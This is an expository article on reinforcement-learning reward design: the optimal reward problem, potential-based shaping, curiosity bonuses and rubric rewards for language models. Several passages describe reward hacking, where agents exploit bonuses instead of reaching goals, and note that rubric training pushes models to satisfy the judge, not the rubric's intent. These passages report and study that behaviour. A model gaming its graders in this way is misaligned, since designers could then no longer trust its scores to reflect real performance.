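# Should the reward given to a learning agent differ from the objective it serves?

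## Objectives, rewards and learners with limits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent or the learner, acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it has just done, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Roboticists use the method to make machines walk and handle objects, and over the past few years it has become a main stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

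The designer of a learning agent has an objective for it and must choose its reward. The obvious choice is to reward exactly that objective, and many practitioners do so without much thought. But in a line of experiments that began in 2009, some agents served the designer's objective better when they were rewarded for something else. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results.

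### A bird, three corridors and a worm

A small simulated world from *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) illustrates most of the vocabulary. A bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can cross between corridors only in the left-hand column. A worm lies at the dead end of one corridor. At every time step, the bird either moves one square or eats. If it eats on the worm's square, the worm disappears and a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird is full for one time step, then hungry again.

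The state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the bird's square, the worm's square and whether the bird is hungry. An action is something the bird can do in one time step, and a policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training changes the policy.

The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible per time step over a long life. This is the objective, the standard by which the designer judges the trained bird. Sorg and colleagues write it as a function that gives 1 on each step when the bird has just eaten and 0 on every other step. The training reward is the number that the bird's own algorithm works with, and it may come from the same function or a different one.

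An agent tries to collect a large total of reward, the return, and most algorithms count distant rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount, γ, once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The bird's discount factor is 0.99, so a worm it will reach ten steps later than another counts for about 0.90 as much. The designer does not discount and takes the average per step, so the two differ slightly even when both use the 1-for-a-worm function. This difference is useful because, as Sorg (2011) explains in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, discounting makes a bird that plans only a few steps ahead go for the worm promptly. Without discounting, the bird could just as well put off eating until the last step it can foresee.

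The bird counts how often each result followed each action in each state and uses the proportions to estimate what will follow next time. It then looks ahead a fixed number of steps, finds the best return within that range, and takes the first action toward it. If several actions tie, it picks one at random.

### Two jobs for one function

In ordinary practice, the designer would give the bird the 1-for-a-worm function unchanged as its reward. The function then has two uses, which *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls evaluation and guidance. The designer uses it to judge how well the bird has lived, and the bird's algorithm uses it to decide where to go next.

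The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not require the reward and the objective to be the same function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) pointed out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory works for rewards from any source, as long as their size is limited. In their account of animals, the two functions differ. Natural selection favours reproductive success, but an animal learns from food, play and discovery, which evolution probably made pleasant because they helped its ancestors to reproduce.

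To judge a learner, a reward function must give the right total at the end, but to guide one, it must distinguish between the actions available now. Suppose the bird can look only three steps ahead and stands at the end of the top corridor, while the worm lies at the end of the bottom one, six moves away. Every route earns zero within three steps, so all actions tie and the bird wanders at random. The function that gives 1 for a worm measures this bird's performance perfectly but gives it no guidance in that state.

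### Learners with limits

A bird that looks eight steps ahead never has this trouble, because no state in its world requires looking further. The short-sighted bird is a bounded learner, meaning that limits on its planning, memory, perception, model, algorithm or training time keep it from the best possible behaviour. Sorg makes this precise by considering the set of all possible agents, where an agent is any rule that maps a history of observations and actions to a next action. A designer with a real computer can build only some of these agents, and the best agent in the full set is usually not among them.

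Besides the limit on planning depth just described, Sorg and colleagues tested limits on perception and on the learned model. To limit perception, they let the bird see the worm only when it stood on the worm's square. The bird also had no record of which corridor ends it had checked since its last meal, so even unlimited planning could not take it straight to food. To limit the learned model, they put two dark squares in the middle of the grid that the bird could not tell apart. Its tallies combined the two squares, so its predictions there stayed wrong however long it practised.

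Their last experiment used the acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip above a line. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds, all continuous, so no table can hold a separate entry for every combination. The learner cuts each quantity into bins and treats states in the same bins alike, which is an example of function approximation. Coarse bins let the learner quickly apply experience to similar states, but they hide distinctions that may matter. The learner's algorithm probably limits it too. It uses Q-learning, a standard rule for updating estimates of future return, which Sorg and colleagues thought was unlikely to be the best way to learn the task.

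Training time is a separate limit, as an example in Sorg's dissertation shows. On a larger grid, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use a worm as bait to catch a fish, worth 1.0. To fish, the agent must carry the worm across the grid without eating it, and one of Sorg's agents took about 12,000 steps to learn this. At that rate, an agent that lives for 5,000 steps would run out of time before learning to fish, even with sound perception and planning.

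### Who supplies the reward now

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. Developers usually train it with a policy gradient method. At each step, the model makes several attempts at each task and a grader scores them. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable, by an amount that depends on how far each score is from the others. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 1,568 tasks per step with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per step, and a cost of $2.6 million for this stage of training the larger of two models.

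In a scheme like this, only differences between scores count. If all sixteen attempts earn the same score, the algorithm has no basis for making any of them more or less likely, and Xiaomi filters out tasks that every attempt passes or every attempt fails. A grader can correctly fail all sixteen attempts and still give the model nothing to learn from, which is close to the short-sighted bird's problem.

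In robotics, people have long written reward functions by hand. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe this work as slow, brittle and mostly trial and error in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. A humanoid robot that is supposed to push a package gently to a target may learn to throw it if the reward is mainly for the package getting there.

People can also supply judgements instead of formulas. They compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one, and engineers train a network, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new outputs in place of people, giving each a single number without reasons. According to *RubricHub* (2026), the early methods for aligning language models relied mainly on such human comparisons.

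Language models can write reward code. Given a description of the task, the model produces a short program that computes the reward from quantities in a simulator, such as positions and contacts. Lee and colleagues credit a system named Eureka with introducing the approach, in which the model also revises its programs based on how well agents trained with them perform.

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output meets a criterion. For mathematics and programming, it can simply compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. For part of its training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from such checks without a reward model. But the checks did not capture everything its developers wanted. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a sister model trained purely on rule-based rewards had poor language skills and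 mixed languages in its answers, and that the developers added later training stages to fix this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) identifies the need for a correct answer to check against as the main restriction on using such verifiers.

Medical advice or an essay has no answer key, and there developers increasingly turn to rubrics. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the usual arithmetic: a verifier, now a language model, rules yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is

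$$r = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Negative weights mark faults. In an invented rubric for a question about chest pain, an answer earns 5 points for urging the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus 4 for recommending a drug without any warning. An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 8, or 0.5.

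Language models now often both write the rubric and apply it. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model receives each query with seven existing answers, ranked from best to worst, and writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The rubric then stays fixed throughout training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the criteria and the model that judges by them. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) say that one advantage of rubrics is that people can read them, but warn that the wording can be ambiguous and its meaning can drift. Xiaomi uses model graders even for tasks that have tests, to distinguish good solutions from those that merely pass. The graders account for 12.7% of the reinforcement learning cost of its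 larger model.

All of these are usually proxy rewards, which designers use because they cannot score the objective directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training with a rubric pushes the model to pass the rubric as the training-time judge applies it, which is not the same as doing what the rubric's author intended. When a learner scores high on the training reward but does badly on the objective, researchers call it reward hacking.

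### The question, and two others close to it

Fix a learner, a world and an objective. Now imagine training that learner once on each reward in some set of candidates, and scoring every result by the objective. Which reward wins? Sorg calls this the optimal reward problem, and Lee and colleagues use the name reward design problem for a version in which a written instruction stands in for the objective. In Sorg's notation,

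$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

Here G(R) is the agent with training reward R, M is its world, h is the history produced when the agent acts there, and U_O is the designer's evaluation of that history. The training reward appears only inside the agent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) has the same two-level structure, in which the person overseeing training cares about the behaviour that rewards produce and not directly about the rewards.

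If the objective is one of the candidate rewards, the best of them can't do worse than the objective, by definition. So the interesting questions are when it does strictly better, and whether a designer who knows this should use it.

Writing down the objective is a separate problem, though the two are easy to confuse. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer punishes crashes and rewards arrival. The car drives on the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalize it for doing so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a designer in this position, whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly. As a remedy, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose breaking the task into basic objectives, choosing measurable quantities that capture them, and fitting the weights by asking the designer to choose between alternatives.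 Sorg, like Bratman and colleagues, sets this problem aside and assumes that the designer's objective is known.

The optimal reward problem takes the designer's objective as given. Whether that objective is good is a separate question. For example, a designer may be wrong to want people to click on more advertisements.

The separation is harder to maintain with language models, because the designer can seldom score the objective, and because the reward differs from it whether or not anyone intended it to. Still, a difference the designer chose to help the learner is distinct from one the designer accepted for lack of a better option, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

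Researchers hold three main views on whether the reward should differ from the objective. Some hold that the reward should match the objective, and that any help for a weak learner should come from other parts of its design. Others treat the reward as a setting of the agent, like planning depth, that should be adjusted to the learner's limits. A third group regards the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, or as a teaching signal that shapes behaviour, rather than as a goal.

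Researchers disagree partly about practical matters. Searching for a better reward uses computation that the learner could have spent on improving its behaviour, and it is unclear how much of that search models can take over. For language models, the dispute is about fidelity, which is how closely a reward agrees with the objective, and about whether the most faithful reward also trains the best model. Researchers also disagree about how well a reward fitted to a weak learner works once the learner grows stronger, and about what a trained agent does in situations it never met in training. In those situations, it may competently pursue a goal that fitted the reward but was never the objective, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Finally, they disagree about auditability, which is whether an outsider who reads a reward that does not state the objective can tell what behaviour it will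 produce and whether that behaviour serves the objective.

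## The view that the reward should state the objective

The simplest answer to the reward design problem is to use the designer's own objective as the reward. The argument starts from the claim that a reward can express any reasonable goal. An ideal learner finds the policy with the highest return, so if its reward is the objective, it finds the policy the designer likes best. No other reward can do better for such a learner, as even researchers who fit rewards to weak learners conjecture, and many would do worse. On this view, if the learner is weak, the designer should improve its planning depth, memory or exploration rather than change the reward.

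### Can a reward express any goal?

This view starts from the reward hypothesis, formulated by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, since the world may be unpredictable. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

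Four of the conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. A person must either prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them, and their preferences must not be circular. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate (independence). If the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between the apple and chocolate must be as good as the banana (continuity).

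These four are enough to give every history a utility, and the reward for a step could simply be the change in utility it brings. But computing that reward may take a complete memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for one. Put the same step *t* in front of two different histories. The condition requires that this shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that does not depend on which histories they are. Utility then builds up one step at a time:

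$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *t·h* is the history *h* with step *t* in front. This is the return from the bird's world, except that the discount may vary between steps. The result also covers the goals of a designer who observes more than the agent does, which is the case that matters here.

Some ordinary goals fail the test. Suppose a taxi company wants the most income from a self-driving car, provided it expects no more than one scrape a year. An assertive driving style earns 100 with 1.5 expected scrapes, and a gentle style earns 80 with 1, so the company chooses gentle. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the car uses the chosen style or spends the year on a quiet route with 0.2 expected scrapes. Both styles now stay under the limit (0.85 and 0.6 expected scrapes), so the company switches to assertive, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that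 goals that maximize one quantity subject to a limit on another can also violate continuity. A goal that penalizes variable returns can break the fifth condition, because the best choice depends on what the agent has already earned. The designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on a fuller record of the agent's history.

The reward hypothesis holds for a designer who is willing to weigh everything, including scrapes, on a single numerical scale. That is a real restriction, but the argument probably has a bigger weakness, which is that the theorem proves a suitable reward exists without showing that a given learner, starting from nothing, would make progress with it.

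### A bonus that backfires

An agent starts in state A. From A it can step to B, and from B it can step back to A or to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run of the task). With a discount of 0.9, going straight to the goal gives a discounted reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving back and forth between A and B gives no reward.

To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. Finishing now earns 3 + 0.9 × (10 + 3) = 14.7. But an agent that shuttles between A and B collects the bonus on every second step, forever:

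$$3 + 0.9^2 \cdot 3 + 0.9^4 \cdot 3 + \dots = \frac{3}{1 - 0.81} \approx 15.8$$

The best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal, and a more capable learner is more likely to find that policy. Any bonus above about 2.68 has this effect. A smaller bonus is harmless, but to find the threshold the designer has to work out the returns of the competing policies, which is difficult in a realistic task.

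In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding toward a goal, but they did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

### Additions that cancel out

An obvious repair is to take the 3 points back whenever the agent retreats from B to A. This almost works. Because the penalty arrives one step after the bonus, the discount shrinks it to 2.7, and each lap still earns 0.3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the exact correction. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the amount

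$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(goal) = 0. Stepping from A to B now adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 to the reward, and stepping back subtracts 3. The total is 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 for a lap and 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9 for finishing, the same as before the designer added anything.

The proof that this always works is short. Add up the extra rewards along any path of *N* steps, discounting each in the usual way:

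$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If the process runs forever and the potentials are bounded, the last term goes to zero because γ^N does. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy loses the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best and, as Klassen points out, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

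Shaping needs some care when episodes end, because the agent can influence which state it ends in. Suppose the agent in state A could also leave through a side exit that gives no reward, and the designer had given the exit a potential of 12. Leaving would give the agent 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 9 it gets for reaching the goal. The standard fix is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, trace this fix to a 2017 paper by Grzes.

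Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change without this form, other than multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, makes the wrong policy best in some environment. Roughly, a bonus without this form gives more reward for one way of getting somewhere than for another, and there is always a possible environment where the two ways are otherwise so close in value that the bonus decides between them. The converse applies when a designer wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment works. In a known environment, many other bonuses are safe, like a bonus of 2 in the example above. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to the reward that preserves the best policies of a given task.

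Given these theorems, someone who thinks the reward should state the objective can still let a designer add hints to the reward, as long as the hints cancel out.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Many popular hints, such as bonuses for exploration, do not cancel. In some tasks the reward is so rare that an agent acting at random almost never sees it. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a random agent finds the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, a bonus based on the agent's own learning rather than the task. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trains a network to predict what the agent will observe next and rewards the agent for the network's errors. The bonus shrinks as places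 become familiar and predictable, so the agent moves on. With this bonus and no reward from the game, an agent made significant progress through the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

The bonus causes trouble when something in the environment stays unpredictable. For example, the maze might contain a television and a button that switches it to a random channel. *CIG* (2026) explains that the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, so no model could predict the image after each press. The bonus never runs out, and an agent that maximizes it can keep pressing the button forever.

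This began as a thought experiment, which *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested by putting a simulated television in a maze. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to collect the reward consistently in long enough runs. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent that trained by trying to reach a stated goal. The distraction did fairly little damage in that test, cutting the first agent's success rate by about 11% and the second's by 8%.

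Changing what counts as curiosity helps only partly. One alternative is to reward the drop in prediction error after each update, on the theory that an agent doesn't get better at predicting noise. But *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) finds that noise still produces spurious reward if the agent estimates this drop from a single sample. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes its own measure of learning progress and calls robust exploration near such distractions an open problem. Random network distillation rewards the agent for states where a network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed network. As a side effect, its agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* repeatedly jumped back and forth over a moving skull and got on and off disappearing bridges, which its developers called "dancing with skulls."

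### Shaping what the agent knows

The 1999 theorem can't be used directly to repair a curiosity bonus, because the theorem's potential depends only on the state of the world, while the bonus depends on what the agent has already seen. The bonus should be smaller on the second visit to a room than on the first, even if the room is the same.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, get around this by defining the state as the agent's physical situation together with its entire history of observations, actions and rewards, so that it includes everything the agent could know. The value of a state then has two parts. The value of opportunity is the return the agent could expect from its physical situation if it had learned nothing. The value of information is how much more it can expect because of what it has learned. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive information value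 because the agent can then search elsewhere. Watching hours of television adds information to the history, but none of it raises the return, so its value is zero. On this account, prediction error fails as a bonus because it measures the amount of information rather than its value.

A designer can define the potential φ on the agent's history *h*ₜ and add γφ(*h*ₜ) − φ(*h*ₜ₋₁) to the reward at each step. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this doesn't change which learning algorithm is best for the range of worlds the designer expects. They tested it on a two-armed slot machine with ten pulls per game, where one arm paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. During training, they added a hint to stick with the first arm that paid. When the hint was a potential, training found the best strategy faster. The same hint as a plain bonus produced a player that kept pulling the first arm that paid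 whatever happened next, even if it was the bad arm and had paid by luck.

For an ordinary learner, which looks for a good policy in one world, the guarantee also requires that the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit. The cancelling sum then leaves only the potential at the end of each episode. Because the potential must eventually almost stop rising, no policy can gain much from it late in training. The number of different levers tried is a potential of this kind. In a world with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, using this potential made an agent try more levers and then settle on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour kept the agent switching between the right lever and useless ones.

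To address the television problem, Lidayan and colleagues propose replacing prediction error with two potentials. One is the highest accuracy that the agent's predictive model has reached on a fixed set of examples, which watching television cannot raise forever. The other is an ordinary state potential that is high where a fixed model predicts badly. It rewards the agent for arriving at the television but gives no net reward for staying.

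Their most telling experiment on this question uses Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. The reward is −1 per step until it gets out or 200 steps pass. They first added a bonus for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley. The car climbed higher early in training, but it eventually learned to avoid the exit and collect the bonus instead, which is reward hacking. They then turned the same distance into a classic potential, which satisfies the theorem. This stopped the hacking, but the car did no better than with no hint at all, possibly because it lost points each time it rolled back, which it has to do to build momentum. Only a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far both preserved the best policy and got the car out sooner.

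### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues found a more direct way to make a curiosity bonus cancel. The agent receives the bonus as usual and, at the last step of the episode, pays all of it back. As the repayment comes late, the designer has to scale it up to undo the discount:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

Total intrinsic return is then zero for every policy. The delay is deliberate, because an agent that learns from rewards as they arrive will follow the bonus for a while before it finds that the bonus adds nothing to its total return.

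They tested this in a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a bonus for squares it had rarely visited. In the setting where the plain bonus most often changed the best policy, agents with the plain bonus took about 6.1 million training steps to learn the task and then needed 62 moves per episode on average. With repayment, plus a correction that subtracts the average bonus from each payment, they took about 1.3 million steps and needed 51 moves. This is good evidence for cancelling hints. But agents given repayment *without* the correction timed out in almost every episode, as did agents trained on the task's reward alone. Forbes and colleagues had predicted problems for the uncorrected version, because the agent learns from a huge charge at the end that wherever it finishes is bad. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two versions, since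 both have the same best policy.

The method then failed on a larger task. In Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, agents with repayment never scored a point in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the formula makes late repayments very large. With a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a repayment of about 23,000. Repaying after a short delay avoided such large repayments but still did worse than the ordinary novelty bonus, which has no guarantee.

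They also tried fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training, so that the reward ended up equal to the objective. Agents did well at first, but their game scores dropped as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. This result is awkward for the view that the reward should state the objective, since the learner got worse at the objective as its reward came to match it.

A newer method in the same paper gives the view more support. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions look best for the task, and then only enough to restore their original ranking. The best variant phases these corrections in gradually. It beat the plain novelty bonus in a comparison with 20 runs of each, though the statistical evidence was not overwhelming (p = 0.038). So a reward can preserve the best policy and still help in a hard game. However, the guarantee assumes that the agent estimates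 future return accurately, which it doesn't do early in training.

### Learners that never reach the best policy

All these theorems concern the best policy or the policy a learner settles on once it has converged. A bounded learner may never reach either, so a hint whose effects cancel out in theory may still change how it behaves.

The short-sighted bird looks three steps ahead, so it wanders when the worm is six moves away. If the potential is −0.1 for every move between the bird and the worm, each step toward the worm adds about 0.1 to the reward. The bird can see this within its three steps, so it flies straight to the worm. The hint works because it doesn't cancel when the bird stops adding rewards after three steps. The end term γ³Φ(*s*₃) remains, and because it depends on where the bird goes, it can stand in for the future the bird can't see.

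If the potential is instead −1 for each move between the bird and the worm, then by the theorem the best policy is still the same. But as soon as the bird eats, a new worm appears at least five moves away, so eating earns a reward of 1 and lowers the potential by about 5. The bird looks only three steps ahead and can't earn that back in that time, so it flies to the worm and hovers there without ever eating. It would have done better without the added reward. A bird that looked far enough ahead would eat under either potential.

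The ideal choice of potential is *V**(*s*), the highest return available from each state. An agent that looks only one step ahead then compares

$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

on average over what each action may lead to. This comes to zero for the best action and less than zero for every other, so even complete short-sightedness does no harm. In practice designers estimate *V**. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to approximate the number of steps remaining, and used minus that number as the potential.

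Learners that improve by trial and error respond to shaping differently from planners. Many of them keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based rewards produces exactly the same updates as raising the learner's initial Q-values by the potential. This supports the view that the reward should state the objective, since the designer could put the same knowledge into the initial Q-values and leave the reward unchanged. That works with a table but is harder with a large neural network. As Lidayan and colleagues note, there may be no easy way to write such knowledge into the network before training, whereas adding a term to the reward is easy.

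The equivalence also explains why seemingly harmless details matter. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that whether shaping speeds up learning depends on the initial Q-values and the size of the task's rewards, and that shifting the potential can make shaping more effective. Raising every potential by a constant *c* lowers each step's reward by (1 − γ)*c*. This would not affect an ideal learner, but it changes how a real one explores, because untried actions now look better or worse by comparison.

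An experiment with people provides some of the clearest evidence that cancelling hints can help a limited agent. Psychologists asked 186 participants to fly a plane between six cities. Each flight made or lost points, and the most profitable route began with a heavy loss, which people tend to avoid. Participants who saw only the true payoffs lost a median of 18.75 points per trial. Another group saw payoffs shaped with *V** and gained a median of 5 points per trial, measured by the true payoffs. Shaping with a rough estimate of *V** also helped, but less. A simple bonus for flying toward the most profitable city, not derived from a potential, did not help.

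In a second experiment, participants improved when the game showed them a single number that combined payoff and bonus. When it showed the two side by side, they did no better than with no bonus, though the sums were identical and anyone who added them could have played perfectly. In a third experiment, people had five tedious writing assignments and would earn $20 for finishing them all. With points computed from *V**, 85% finished, compared with 56% of those who had no points or the same number of points for every task.

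The psychologists had to solve the problem themselves before they could compute these points. That makes sense when the aim is to help a person do something only that person can do. But a designer who knew *V** for a machine's task could derive the best policy directly from it, and so would have no reason to train the machine. In training, then, the potential is nearly always a guess. The theorem guarantees that a bad guess won't mislead an ideal learner, but a bounded learner can still behave like the bird that hovers over its food.

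## The view that the reward should be fitted to the learner

Researchers who hold the second main view judge a reward by what a particular learner will do when it trains on it, rather than by which policy would be best under it. They would fault the reward of the bird that hovers over its food, because the bird never eats, even though the best policy under that reward is exactly right. Singh and colleagues proposed this view in 2009. A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* to learners that cannot see everything they need to know. Sorg and colleagues advised engineers that, because agents are nearly always limited, designers should often give them goals that differ from the designers' own, and that which goals work best depends on the agents' limits.

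On this view, the designer should choose the reward like any other setting of the agent, by trying values and keeping what works.

### A search around a search

Sorg's formula for the best reward covers a single world *M*. Singh and colleagues average over a range of worlds *P* in which the learner may find itself:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle}\left[\,U_O(h)\,\right]$$

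The designer thus tests each candidate *R* over many lives, each in a world drawn from the range. Sorg points out that this changes nothing essential, because a range of worlds is equivalent to a single world that begins with a random choice among them.

The formula contains two searches. The inner search is ordinary learning, in which the agent looks for behaviour that earns a lot of *R*. In the outer search, the designer looks for an *R* that makes the inner search turn out well. Testing each candidate *R* takes at least one complete lifetime of learning.

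Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to build into the reward whatever is the same in every world, including the learner's own weaknesses, and the agent to learn the details of its particular world. In an example from their 2009 paper, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from life to life. The objective counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not add to it directly, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty.

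The experimenters tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward also penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough. The better rewards included the need for water, which is the same in every world, and the agent learned where the water was.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, an outer program picks rewards for two agents in the inner search, a solver and an auditor that checks the solver's work. The person in charge wants honest solutions and few unnecessary audits.

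### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues compared six agents to show what a better reward could and could not achieve. Here "settings" means everything about the agent except its reward, such as its planning depth, memory and learning algorithm.

| | Settings the designer already prefers | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings of any possible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward is the objective** | A | B | C |
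| **Reward is the best in the candidate set** | D | E | F |

All six are scored by the objective. Moving right or down in the table can never lower the score, because each move only gives the designer more options. The main claim, which Sorg and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that in many worlds E does strictly better than B, so a good reward recovers part of the score the designer loses by being unable to use C.

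They also conjecture that this benefit vanishes as the limits are removed. As printed in the 2010 paper, the conjecture is that E and F perform equally well, but the reasoning given is about C and F, and Sorg's dissertation states the conjecture for C and F. They argue that the set of all possible agents includes the one that scores highest on the objective, and no change of reward can improve on that agent.

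Nobody can find B or E in practice, because that would require searching all feasible settings, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D. The results show that a better reward helps an agent whose settings are fixed. They don't establish the claim, because the same effort spent on improving the settings might have helped as much.

### Opening boxes before there is any food

The boxes experiment is closer to a fair comparison because the experimenters tried a range of learning and exploration rates for each reward and kept the best.

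Two boxes stand in two corners of a six-by-six grid. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats on that step. An open box has a 10% chance of closing on each step. The objective is the number of meals in a lifetime. The agent learns by Q-learning, and its reward may depend on whether it has just eaten and on the state of the boxes, but not on its location. The experimenters tried 54,000 such rewards.

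In one version, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and food is available throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000.

| Situation | Best reward | Best reward that depends only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

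For the first 10,000 steps, an agent with the right-hand reward gets −0.01 at every step, whatever it does. An agent with the other reward gets 0.04 more whenever it opens a box, so by the time food arrives, it has learned where the boxes are and how to open them. It eats at a nearly constant rate from then on. The first agent only starts to learn that boxes matter when food arrives.

The agent with the best reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while the agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

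A shaping reward that cancels out, the kind Ng and colleagues allow, would probably not have had the same effect, because a Q-learner gradually unlearns it. Singh and colleagues argue that a shaping reward for handling boxes would help only if its influence lasted beyond the half of the agent's life when there is no food.

The penalty for being hungry is only −0.01, but it encourages the agent to explore because it makes untried actions look better by comparison, as does the constant shift in Müller and Kudenko's potentials. When Singh and colleagues set the reward for hungry states to zero, the agent did far worse. A designer who wants the reward to match the objective must still choose how to express that objective as a reward, and for a limited learner that choice affects the result.

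### The bird that goes back to the empty corridor

The most dramatic numbers come from the bird that sees the worm only when standing on it. It plans as far ahead as it likes, and its reward is a weighted sum of two terms,

$$R = \beta_E \cdot [\text{just ate}] + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago, and close to 1 for one it has not taken for a long time. Singh and colleagues averaged the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps over 200 lives.

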